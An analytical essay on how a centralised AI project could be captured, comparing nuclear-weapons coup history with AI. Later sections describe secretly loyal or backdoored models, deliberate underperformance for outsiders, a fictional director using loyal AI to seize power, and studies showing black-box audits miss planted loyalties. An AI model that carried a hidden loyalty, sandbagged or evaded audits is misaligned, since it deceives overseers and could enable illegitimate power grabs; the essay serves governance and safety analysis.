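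Beria's colleagues feared the police more, because they thought he was listening to their conversations and could use the files to have them arrested. Nikita Khrushchev and Malenkov secretly planned his removal with a group of army officers. On 26 June 1953, the officers waited in the next room during a meeting of the party leadership, then came in and seized him. That night, about thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards around the building where he was being held. The plotters had sent the commander of the Moscow military district, who supported Beria, to an exercise in another city. They brought two tank divisions into the capital and kept Beria in an underground bunker so that he couldn't contact his forces.

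The party later claimed that Beria had been planning a coup. A CIA study relays a report that he had moved two police divisions into Moscow, but Torigian finds no reliable evidence of a plot. The men who arrested him were themselves a faction, and they broke several party rules. He was executed in December.

Nuclear weapons could not protect Beria in a meeting room full of hostile officers, and his control of the project gave his rivals another reason to act first. The project continued without him. Military Review's *Thermonuclear summer of 53* notes that the government moved it into a new ministry on the day of his arrest, and the project tested its first thermonuclear bomb less than seven weeks later.

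### The French bomb in Algeria, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving Algeria independence. A nuclear device was at Reggan, a test site in the Sahara about a thousand miles south. General Jean Thiry, who commanded the tests, knew one of the rebels, General Maurice Challe. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe telephoned Thiry and asked him not to explode the bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer.

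The technicians had planned the test for about 1 May, but de Gaulle wanted it sooner, and Paris ordered Thiry to hold it on or after 24 April. Thiry hesitated, perhaps because of the wind and perhaps because he was waiting to see who would win. Some of the soldiers at the site openly sympathised with the rebels. When the core of the device had to be moved to the test tower, the technical director sent a heavily guarded decoy convoy while an engineer drove the core there in his Citroën 2CV. Thiry exploded the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, about four hours after the rebel generals had given up.

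France's motive for exploding the device is disputed. In 1968, the strategist Donald Brennan wrote that France had done it to keep the rebels from capturing the device. French officials later told Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, that this had never happened. OODA Loop's *When Armies Divide* describes the short book in which he returned to the question. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Tertrais takes a position between these two accounts. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle recalled that he wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. If he had feared that the rebels would capture the device, he could have ordered it destroyed at once. But Thiry and the scientists on the site did worry about the rebels, which may be why they went ahead in bad weather. The explosion yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the planned 6 to 18.

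Tertrais's account is the most convincing because it explains both the new date and the three-day delay. It still warrants some caution because he relied partly on information from France's atomic energy agency. Nautilus Institute's *France* argues that experts who depend on state and industry money dominate writing about the country's nuclear weapons.

The rebels couldn't have done much with the device beyond blackmail or publicity. It was built to be assembled by machinery in the test tower, so they would have needed a new way to assemble and detonate it. Tertrais estimates that seizing the site would have taken a regiment of 1,000 to 1,500 men, and the rebels had only about six reliable regiments to hold the main cities. De Gaulle defeated them mostly by other means, including a televised speech on 23 April ordering soldiers not to obey them. Conscripts all over Algeria heard it on transistor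 radios.

### The Soviet briefcase, 1991

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Gorbachev had a briefcase containing a terminal he could use to authorise a nuclear strike. Yazov and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, each had one too.

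In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates testimony from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, all their lines went dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange, which stopped answering soon after 5 p.m. A general involved in the coup told the senior officer that this was how it should be. The next day the officers flew to Moscow with the briefcase, after erasing its memory. Gorbachev didn't regain control until the coup collapsed on 21 August.

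Experts disagree about what the plotters could have done with the other two briefcases. Tsypkin says that operators in Moscow deactivated them, and that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms negotiator, argues in Sokolski and Tertrais that Yazov's and Moiseyev's briefcases became fully functional once Gorbachev's was cut off. Both accounts suggest that the general staff could have retaliated against a nuclear attack without the president, but it is much less clear that anyone could have started a war. It is also uncertain whether Moiseyev supported the coup. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he did, then published a correction.

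Sokov believes the plotters put the nuclear forces on higher alert to warn other countries not to interfere. A former airman told him that crews at a base in the Far East loaded nuclear weapons onto their aircraft on the morning of 19 August. If this is true, the head of the air force, who opposed the coup, couldn't prevent it.

The weapons did not help the plotters against Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance from a building in central Moscow. The plotters used state television, which interrupted its programmes with music from *Swan Lake* and announced that Gorbachev was ill (National Security Archive, 2011). But that evening viewers saw the hands of the plotters' figurehead, Vice President Gennady Yanaev, shaking at a press conference. They also saw Yeltsin standing on a tank. Officers had good reason to doubt that the coup would succeed,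 and many stalled.

Gorbachev lost his nuclear briefcase during the August 1991 coup because the KGB ran his telephones and his bodyguard. The lawful head of an AI project could be just as vulnerable if one security agency managed all the accounts and guarded the building. Soon after the coup, Gorbachev and Yeltsin took control of the leaders' bodyguards and communications away from the KGB.

### Civilian control and coded locks

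The United States argued about who should hold its nuclear weapons soon after it used them. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, and serving military officers could have filled these posts. It also set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held a single day of hearings on the bill before trying to advance it.

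Many Manhattan Project scientists went to Washington to lobby against the bill, although Oppenheimer and a few other leading physicists supported it at first. The opponents feared military control and thought the secrecy rules would cripple research. Supporters replied that the army had built the bomb and knew how to protect it. President Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that would put five full-time civilians in charge. After the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, Congress added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the civilians and appeal against their decisions. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August.

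The new Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the weapons, and Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces in 1948. But weapons in civilian storage wouldn't be much use if the country were attacked by surprise, so the military gradually took over most of them during the 1950s. A civilian AI agency might face the same pressure if generals came to depend on its models. The Atomic Energy Act also required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", which probably did more to prevent misuse than the commissioners' civilian status.

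In 1960, members of that committee inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe. At one base, the only protection was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The government responded by developing coded locks called permissive action links. A weapon with one of these locks can't be armed without a code, which the soldiers guarding it don't have. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. A mutinous unit could therefore have a bomb but be unable to use it.

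The armed forces were slow to adopt the locks because they worried more about failing to fire in a war than about firing without permission. Sokolski and Tertrais report that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had old four-digit locks in the early 1980s. A lock may only delay someone who has plenty of time. When Ukraine inherited Soviet missiles in 1991, Russian experts thought it could gain operational control of them within nine months.

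Encrypting an AI project's weights and storing the key elsewhere gives less protection than locking a nuclear bomb, because the weights must be decrypted whenever the model runs, while a bomb can stay locked for its whole life. A busy project runs its model all day, so soldiers who arrived during working hours would probably find the weights decrypted. Requiring several people to approve sensitive uses could help, but only if some of those people were out of the soldiers' reach.

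### Who would control a Chinese project

The Chinese army belongs to the Communist Party, and soldiers swear to obey the party's leadership. The party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the army. This control nearly broke down during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1966 against his party rivals. Mark Stokes describes in Sokolski and Tertrais how workers at the main nuclear weapons factory split into hostile factions. A radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities. In February 1967, the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site there unless Mao restrained the radicals. In March, the government put the army in charge of the factory and imposed martial law around it.

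China began moving its warheads to tunnels in a remote mountain range two years later. A separate unit looked after them, and it wasn't part of the missile force until 1979. As of 2013, the missile bases normally held only a few warheads each. Stokes thinks fear of another breakdown encouraged this arrangement, though China also wanted to protect the warheads from a Soviet attack. A rebellious missile commander would have had very few warheads to put on the missiles.

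The party's hold over AI companies is strong but divided among many officials. A 2017 law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property for defence. Companies must allow party cells among their staff, and the internet regulator reviews chatbots before the public can use them. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Informal pressure may matter even more. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them, and he disappeared from public view for about three months.

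Xi can use all these powers, but no single official below him commands every AI company. A consolidated project would change this, because someone would have to run it for him.

Xi has also removed many of his most senior officers. The purge reached the missile force in 2023 and two former defence ministers in 2024. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, came under investigation in January 2026, and the army's newspaper accused him of undermining Xi's authority as chairman. The investigation left Xi and one other active member on a commission that had started with seven.

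The purges could mean that Xi is strong enough to remove anyone, that he can't trust even the people he promoted, or both. On Singh's theory, purges make a coup harder to organise, because an officer who sounds out a colleague may be talking to an informer. But they also give officers who expect to be purged next a reason to act first, as Beria's colleagues did.

A consolidated AI project would probably strengthen Xi as long as he was healthy. He could choose its director, dismiss him at any time, and use its models to watch other officials. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, and the danger to the party would come when he died or became seriously ill. The director would then control something that every contender wanted, and the contenders might unite against him before he could use it. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao's death, the troops who guarded the party's leaders arrested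 his widow and three of her allies. As in Moscow in 1953, a small force in the right building was enough to decide the struggle for power.

Xi could reduce this risk by dividing control of the project, for example by having different agencies guard the site, hold the encryption keys and manage the staff. This would make the project slower and harder to run. But Chinese leaders have accepted similar drawbacks with nuclear warheads, and rulers often keep rival security forces to protect themselves against coups.

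### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Thiry had only one device, so he couldn't give it to both de Gaulle and Challe, but an engineer with access to a model's weights could give a copy to each side. If the government has a backup and enough computers elsewhere, it can still run the model after plotters seize the main site. The plotters could also copy the weights and leave before loyal troops arrived.

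Copying also makes it easier to rescue a model. In January 1990, Soviet crews had to fly nuclear weapons out of Baku, in Azerbaijan, during a nationalist uprising. Civilians blocked the runway, and according to an anonymous participant quoted by Sokov, one bomber fired its cannon into the concrete to scare them away. An AI project's staff could instead send the weights to another data centre and delete the local copy, if they had prepared for this.

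Like a bomb, the compute can't be copied, and only one side can hold it. But a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Unless a captured site has its own power station, the government may be able to shut it down by cutting off the supply.

The biggest difference is that AI could be useful during the coup. The nuclear weapons in these cases didn't help anyone win over hesitant officers, but a capable model could search officers' messages for signs of doubt and write a different appeal to each of them. It could also produce fake videos of generals announcing their support, or break into the networks the government needed to reply. Khrushchev and Malenkov avoided discussing their plot at Malenkov's home for fear that Beria was listening. They later learned that he wasn't, but a model could monitor thousands of conversations at once.

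Some of these advantages might not last. If officers know that anyone can fake a general's voice, they may ignore broadcasts and keep following their existing orders, which would usually help the government. The plotters would also rely on a system they had controlled for only a few hours, and its staff might sabotage it.

Singh's theory would apply less well to robot soldiers, because their behavior need not depend on which side is winning. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of an automated army if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A government that wanted to keep its robots out of politics might consider that design the safest choice.

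## Capture by a small group inside the project

The people who train the model could capture the project without the army or an order from the president. They already work inside it, whereas a rebellious general would have to get his soldiers in. They could keep the strongest version of the model for themselves, or change how it behaves for everyone else.

Even a small change could help the group. AI Futures Project mentions privileged access and a biased model spec as milder possibilities than a fully loyal model. If an engineer added a line to the spec that made the model slightly favour the project director's proposals, the director would gain some influence over every official who asked the model for advice.

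A secret loyalty could also hide how capable the model is. Forethought describes a system that helps one person as well as it can and deliberately does worse for everyone else. Government testers would underestimate it, and that person's opponents would get bad advice from it.

### How a loyalty could pass from one model to the next

In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the US government launches a single national project, Project Prometheus, in 2030 and gives its director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

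Each generation of models then passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's staff know far more about AI than they do. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

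The loyalty can spread because AI models help build their successors. They can write training code, produce training examples, and grade the new model's answers. Reeves gives his order while the loyal systems are still doing research inside the project, long before any army uses their successors.

Nobody has shown that the whole chain would work. On AXRP, Davidson pointed out that today's models behave too erratically for anyone to rely on a hidden loyalty. A researcher might also invent a new test for hidden loyalties five years later and run it on stored weights. An army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, not copies of one model, so the loyal model would have to help design them all to obey the same person while contractors and officers checked the designs for flaws. A president who openly demands obedient robots doesn't have these problems, because he can claim a legitimate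 reason for it.

Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, also objected that someone who can make a model deceive everyone else should worry that it is deceiving him too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter a chief executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests out of the model's training. He also thought that a company willing to release the model had already accepted most of the risk. But he agreed that a plotter might have to deploy the model in the army sooner than he otherwise would, which could make a cautious person hesitate.

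### Where a reviewer could interrupt it

An army's own tests may come too late, because by the time it buys a system, models loyal to the group inside the project could have worked hard to make sure the system passes. Forethought therefore thinks the crucial checks may be on models that only the project's staff use.

For now, people still do much of the work, and some are better placed than others to tamper with it. Davidson suggested that these include the staff who handle the last stage of training, when a model acquires its particular personality and goals. Another team normally tests the result, so plotters would want to have the testers on their side, or at least to know the tests in advance. A laboratory can make this harder by keeping the two teams apart.

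Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code. It also wants auditors to see the training data, the code's change history, and the logs. The project should take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, so it would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty that was already in them.

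If AI models both write and review the code, one loyal generation could approve its own tampering. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of the separate stages even after AI can do all the work. In its scenario, nobody could stop Reeves from replacing the people who might have caught him.

### How often auditors find hidden objectives

In January 2024, researchers led by Anthropic published an experiment with "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared. Safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and some of it taught the models to hide the behaviour better. Some of the same researchers later found that a fairly simple check of the models' internal activity could detect the hidden behaviour.

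*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The fourth team could question the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data. In the other exercise, outside questioning wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench, published in February 2026, contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One of these behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model repeatedly and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

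More tools did not always help. One technique meant to make the models more honest reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%. The models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

These figures could be too low for a real audit, because the auditor was a small model and a stronger one might do better. They could also be too high, because the auditor was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, and because Sheshadri and colleagues think behaviours planted by a short round of extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually.

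The closest test of a secret loyalty came in May 2026. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small models to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged users to act, even violently, on extreme views that would benefit the politician, but otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

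Auditors who questioned the models from outside found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Telling them the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared didn't help. When they knew the politician, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the method. Each combination had only 30 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In a national project, fairly few people might benefit from a model's loyalty, so an auditor could start with the president, the director and a few others. But the auditor would have to test the model for loyalty to each person in many different circumstances, which Lamerton and Roger say would soon become too expensive. The tests could also lead to false accusations. When the auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of tests before anyone had trained it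 to be loyal.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those did promote it. When about 3% of the data did, three got the highest rating, and one of those promoted it. The check probably missed many of the bad examples, but one is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilled attacker might make the data look harmless. Auditors would also need to know that the project had given them all of its data.

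Together these experiments show that people can hide an objective in a model and that questioning the model often fails to reveal it. But the models' loyalty was only a tendency to give certain answers in certain conversations, which is far less than a coup would require. None of them planned anything over months or designed a loyal successor, and all were much weaker than the best models.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

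In 2025, people inside Elon Musk's company xAI twice changed what its chatbot Grok told the public. The company said they did so without permission. They edited Grok's system prompt, the written instructions a company gives a model before each conversation, rather than retraining the model.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who thought it would help had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed it after users complained.

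On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, but it didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

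The incidents show that one person with the right access could quickly change the political answers of a widely used AI system. But both changes were crude, and the public noticed them. Removing a line of text is also much easier than removing a loyalty from a model's weights. An official who changed the prompt of a classified model would have fewer users to worry about, and those who noticed something odd couldn't post it online.

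xAI's new review rules applied to employees, but the owner of a company can authorise his own changes. Davidson said on AXRP that Musk was altering Grok's prompts "in a totally shameless way" to promote political views he liked. xAI would presumably call such changes ordinary management.

A model can favour its owner without anyone intending it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. xAI also said it had changed the prompt to stop this. Users could see the searches, so the loyalty wasn't secret, but an auditor who found similar behaviour in a national project might struggle to prove that anyone had planted it.

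### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how control of the leading project might narrow to a small group without a coup. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that the newest model from OpenBrain, the fictional American company running the project, may be misaligned. In response, the government sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and officials to manage the project jointly. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but decides against it after employees protest.

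The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee decides to stop using the suspect model and build a safer one. To keep America ahead of China in the meantime, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

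The members of the committee realise that whoever the new AI obeys could become extremely powerful, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world. The model spec is vague about whose orders come first. In the ending summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the project builds a superintelligence aligned with the committee. By then, no comparable American project exists to check it.

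*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also suggests that the Defense Production Act may allow a government to centralise AI development. But the forced sale in the scenario goes further than the act's remaining powers clearly allow, since they no longer include requisitioning property.

AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this ending. The group said that it disagreed with many of the choices made in the ending and that the ending relied on optimistic technical assumptions. Its *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls the concentration of power in the committee "less-than-desirable". The chief executive is only one of several members, which gives the others some protection from him. But the officials on the committee would need the company's engineers to tell them whether the model obeyed the whole committee. If the engineers had made it loyal to the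 chief executive, the officials could keep voting without knowing that their votes no longer mattered.

Members of AI Futures Project guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. Some readers thought the danger was smaller. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, doubted that a loyal AI's subtle manipulation of politics would multiply the chief executive's odds by more than ten. The commenter thought the odds started so low that the chief executive would still probably fail. Odds of 1 to 1,000, for example, would rise to only 1 to 100. The commenter admitted to knowing little about how easily such manipulation can shift political power.

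### Detection in one project and in several

A rival laboratory has skilled researchers, its own powerful models and a commercial reason to expose tampering. If two laboratories train their models separately, a secret loyalty in one model doesn't make one in the other much more likely. Davidson suggested on AXRP that the laboratories' models could audit each other. An army could also let one company's system control a robot and give another company's system the power to switch it off.

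A single national project would have no comparable project to check it. Forethought expects the project would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties in AI systems. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might have the same secret loyalty.

But rivals would have trouble using their skill because they can't inspect one another's weights and training records. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards switched off, but neither handed over its weights or training data. Each could only question the other's models from outside, the approach that worked so badly in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. A rival can't check another company's training data without seeing some of its most valuable trade secrets. A rival also gains from making a false accusation, so the public might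 not believe a true one.

A rival can still develop better tests for an independent auditor who has access to both companies' records, and its former employees can work for the auditor. A national project could open its records more fully than competing companies would, since it has no domestic rival to hide them from. But the inspectors would need staff and AI tools good enough to understand those records, and if they had to borrow either from the project, its managers could influence what they found.

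## Whether one project is easier to capture than several: the argument

Rival laboratories can protect a country by having models that are about equally good, even if they never inspect each other's. If someone captures one of five equal laboratories, the other four can still help the courts, the police and the opposition. Davidson and Hadshar used this argument against merging the laboratories in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024, updated March 2025). But five laboratories also give someone seeking control five chances to find a weak one, and whether that matters depends on how many they need to capture.

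### Why a merger might help a captor

Davidson and Hadshar use "Western" mostly to mean American. They call AI development centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, so a government that licensed several firms' training runs would not have centralised it.

They expect competition to spread access to AI. A firm that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals that sell theirs, so courts, newspapers and political parties can buy models close to the best. A single project would have no competitor to lose customers to, so its managers could keep the strongest model for themselves. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a monopolist would be eager to sell because it could charge very high prices. The authors replied that it could sell weaker models at a large markup and use the best ones to entrench its position.

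Competition gives the opposition better access to advanced models only if at least one leading laboratory releases its best ones. If all the leading laboratories kept their best models in-house for safety reasons, the opposition would have no better access than under a merger, though anyone who captured one laboratory would still face equally capable rivals.

A merger would also bring the project closer to the White House. If five firms work with the government, the president doesn't have time to be closely involved with all of them. A single project would get much more of his attention and could draw on government resources besides AI. The project and the government would each become less independent of the other.

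Congress could set limits on a single project, such as forbidding it to lobby or to invest in media companies. Davidson and Hadshar think such limits are weaker than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A firm that stops selling its best model loses money whoever is in office, but a rule that a national project must share its best model depends on officials to enforce it, and they may be the ones who wanted to break it.

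### How sure the authors are

Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good overall. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They also say readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good.

They list several ways they could be wrong. It might be possible to secure one project well enough but not several. Regulation might fail to stop several firms from racing each other and neglecting safety. There might be a way to design reliable protection against a coup for a single project, although they have seen nothing very convincing. The danger of AI itself taking over might also outweigh the danger of a human captor. They doubt this, partly because they put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many of their readers would put it.

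The paper concedes in a footnote that fierce competition could make it easier for a chief executive to build a secret loyalty into a model, since he could say there was no time for proper checks. It also says the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That weakens any general claim that several firms are safer, because five badly run firms could be worse than one well-run project.

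### Objections from readers

One commenter compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous balls. Each extra project is another draw, and one bad ball might be enough for a catastrophe. The commenter thought attackers usually have the advantage over defenders with similar resources, and gave engineered pandemics as an example.

The comment was about AI systems that escape human control, but it also applies to captors. If a captor only wants to threaten mass death, capturing one firm may be enough, and the four honest firms may not be able to stop him. A captor who wants to govern the country has a harder task, because he has to defeat or outmanoeuvre people who could use the other four firms' models.

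One author replied that a single good laboratory might save the rest, for example by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it. He thought this better described current AI and the next few years, but accepted that the situation could easily reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

A comment in the same discussion used an example to show how the number of projects affects the chance of theft. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects, it has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%. Its chance of stealing from at least one is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. By the same figures, its chance of stealing from all three is only about 4%. Having several projects therefore helps a thief, who needs only one copy, but hinders someone who wants to be the only person in the country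 with such a system and so has to deal with all three.

Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. An author answered that each project only needs to be secure enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five projects very strongly, at level 4 and perhaps level 5 on a common five-level scale. A merged project might also have more people for a spy to approach. In the author's example, three laboratories employ 100 people each, but a government determined to beat China merges them and expands the staff to 1,000. A larger staff would more clearly help a spy than someone trying to capture the project, because each additional employee who might join the captor might also expose him.

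The authors agreed with a commenter that a government could stop one project more easily than many. That would also help someone trying to capture the project, since an official who can halt all frontier AI research with one order can probably redirect it the same way.

### Aschenbrenner's defence of government control

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries more about a chief executive than about a president. He argues that the head of a private company with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could plausibly overthrow the government. By then, the chief executive wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI would do most of their work. He adds that laboratories have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could misuse the system unnoticed.

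He would rather rely on courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have restrained governments for hundreds of years. He says the special governance structures that AI companies invented collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably a reference to OpenAI's board in 2023. He also points out that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that the country doesn't prevent this by letting private companies have nuclear arsenals.

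This argument is strong if one company is going to end up far ahead of the others, because the choice is then between an unelected executive and a president whom voters can remove. Aschenbrenner expects only two or three leading firms by the time AGI is close, so he has some reason to think one could pull away.

His argument is weaker if several firms stay about equally advanced. Each chief executive then faces competitors with similar systems, as well as a government with police and an army. A president who controls the only project faces no comparable force outside the state. AI could also replace the officials who might refuse his orders, just as it could replace a chief executive's employees.

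Several commenters on the Forethought note distrusted the person likely to hold the office more than the office itself. One had started a similar post but stopped weighing the benefits of a government project because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. The Constitution limits what a president may do with a project but also lets him choose many of the people who run it.

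Aschenbrenner wants other democracies, possibly including Britain, Japan and South Korea, to join the project, partly as a check on how America uses it. An allied government could be a useful check if it had its own staff at the site, because a president can't fire a foreign official. The president could still send the official home, but the ally would then know that something was wrong.

### Whether one project is easier to watch

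Suppose Congress can find only 50 engineers who can read a frontier laboratory's training records and are willing to work as inspectors. Five firms would get ten inspectors each, while a single project would get all 50, who could work in the same place, learn one set of tools and check one set of accounts against one budget.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar argued that researchers in a single project who saw something worrying could stop to investigate without losing ground to a domestic competitor. An oversight body might impose the same pause on several firms, but the commenter thought this would be much harder, especially if most of the talented engineers stayed with the firms.

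These are advantages if the inspectors don't depend on the person they are watching. Fifty inspectors whom the president can dismiss may be very good at catching a disloyal engineer but unable to restrain the president. If five firms each hired their own auditor, the president would have to influence all five, though each might be less thorough.

Security has the same limitation. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former state-backed hackers and special forces operators. It found severe security weaknesses that the country would have to fix with or without a national project, so a merger wouldn't by itself make the work secure. Even if the government fixed them, the guards and vetting officers who kept foreign spies out would take orders from the project's commander.

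### The arithmetic of one firm, most firms or all

A simple model can combine these arguments. Let *n* be the number of firms and *p* the chance that a captor takes a given firm through a separate effort. Let *c* be the chance of common-cause capture, in which one order, law or person takes all the firms at once. "Common-cause capture" adapts the term "common-cause failure" from reliability engineering, where one flood might disable both a pump and its backup.

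Either the common cause occurs, with chance *c*, and every firm falls, or it doesn't, and each firm falls or survives independently of the others. Therefore:

chance that at least one falls = *c* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

chance that all fall = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

This comparison uses illustrative numbers: five firms, with *p* = 5% and *c* = 3%, against a single project with a 10% chance of capture. Nobody can estimate these inputs from experience, because no country has run a consolidated AGI project.

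Without a common cause, the chance that all five firms stay free is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance that at least one is captured is 22.6%. Multiplying this by the 97% chance of no common cause, then adding the 3% chance of one, gives a 24.9% overall chance that at least one firm is captured. The chance that all five are captured separately is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, so nearly all of the 3.0% chance of losing every firm comes from the common cause.

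| What the captor needs | Chance with five firms | Chance with a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one firm | 24.9% | 10% |
| One particular firm, such as the leader | 7.9% | 10% |
| Three or more firms | 3.1% | 10% |
| All five firms | 3.0% | 10% |

If capturing one firm is enough, the single project is much safer, and each of the five firms would have to cut *p* from 5% to about 1.5% to match it. If the captor needs most or all of the firms, the single project is more dangerous, and its overseers would have to cut its risk by over two-thirds to match the five firms.

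Capturing one firm out of five will usually do some harm, but less than capturing all of them. With these inputs, there is a 21.9% chance that some but not all of the firms are captured. Five firms are less harmful on average than one project only if such a partial capture does less than about a third as much damage as a total one.

The number of firms matters less than one might expect. With two firms, the chance that both fall is 3.2%, almost as low as with five. But the chance that at least one falls is only 12.5%, half the figure for five. This fits a later comment in the LessWrong discussion, apparently by a co-author, that two projects are probably better than either one or six. Two firms might collude more easily, though, and a president would have fewer managers to win over.

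### How far ahead the leader is

The model treats the firms as equals. If one is so far ahead that nobody can resist whoever controls it, capturing that firm has the same effect as capturing all five. The chance of that happening is 7.9%, not much below the single project's 10%. The leader would probably also attract more attempts. If that raised its chance of a separate capture from 5% to just over 7%, the advantage of having five firms would disappear.

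The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to estimate how far ahead the leader is. On 2 July 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models had led since then, typically for about seven weeks each, and none for as long as 100 days.

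These figures track models rather than firms, so they count a change of leader even when a firm replaces its own top model. OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor o1 held first place in succession for 194 days in 2024 and 2025, so a captor of OpenAI would have kept the lead for over six months. The ranking also counts very small differences as a change of leader, and some of these may be noise.

In September 2026, the leading model was only slightly ahead of its nearest competitor from another developer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so two points represent roughly seven weeks of progress. Fable was ahead of Astra on software engineering, so which model led depended on the task.

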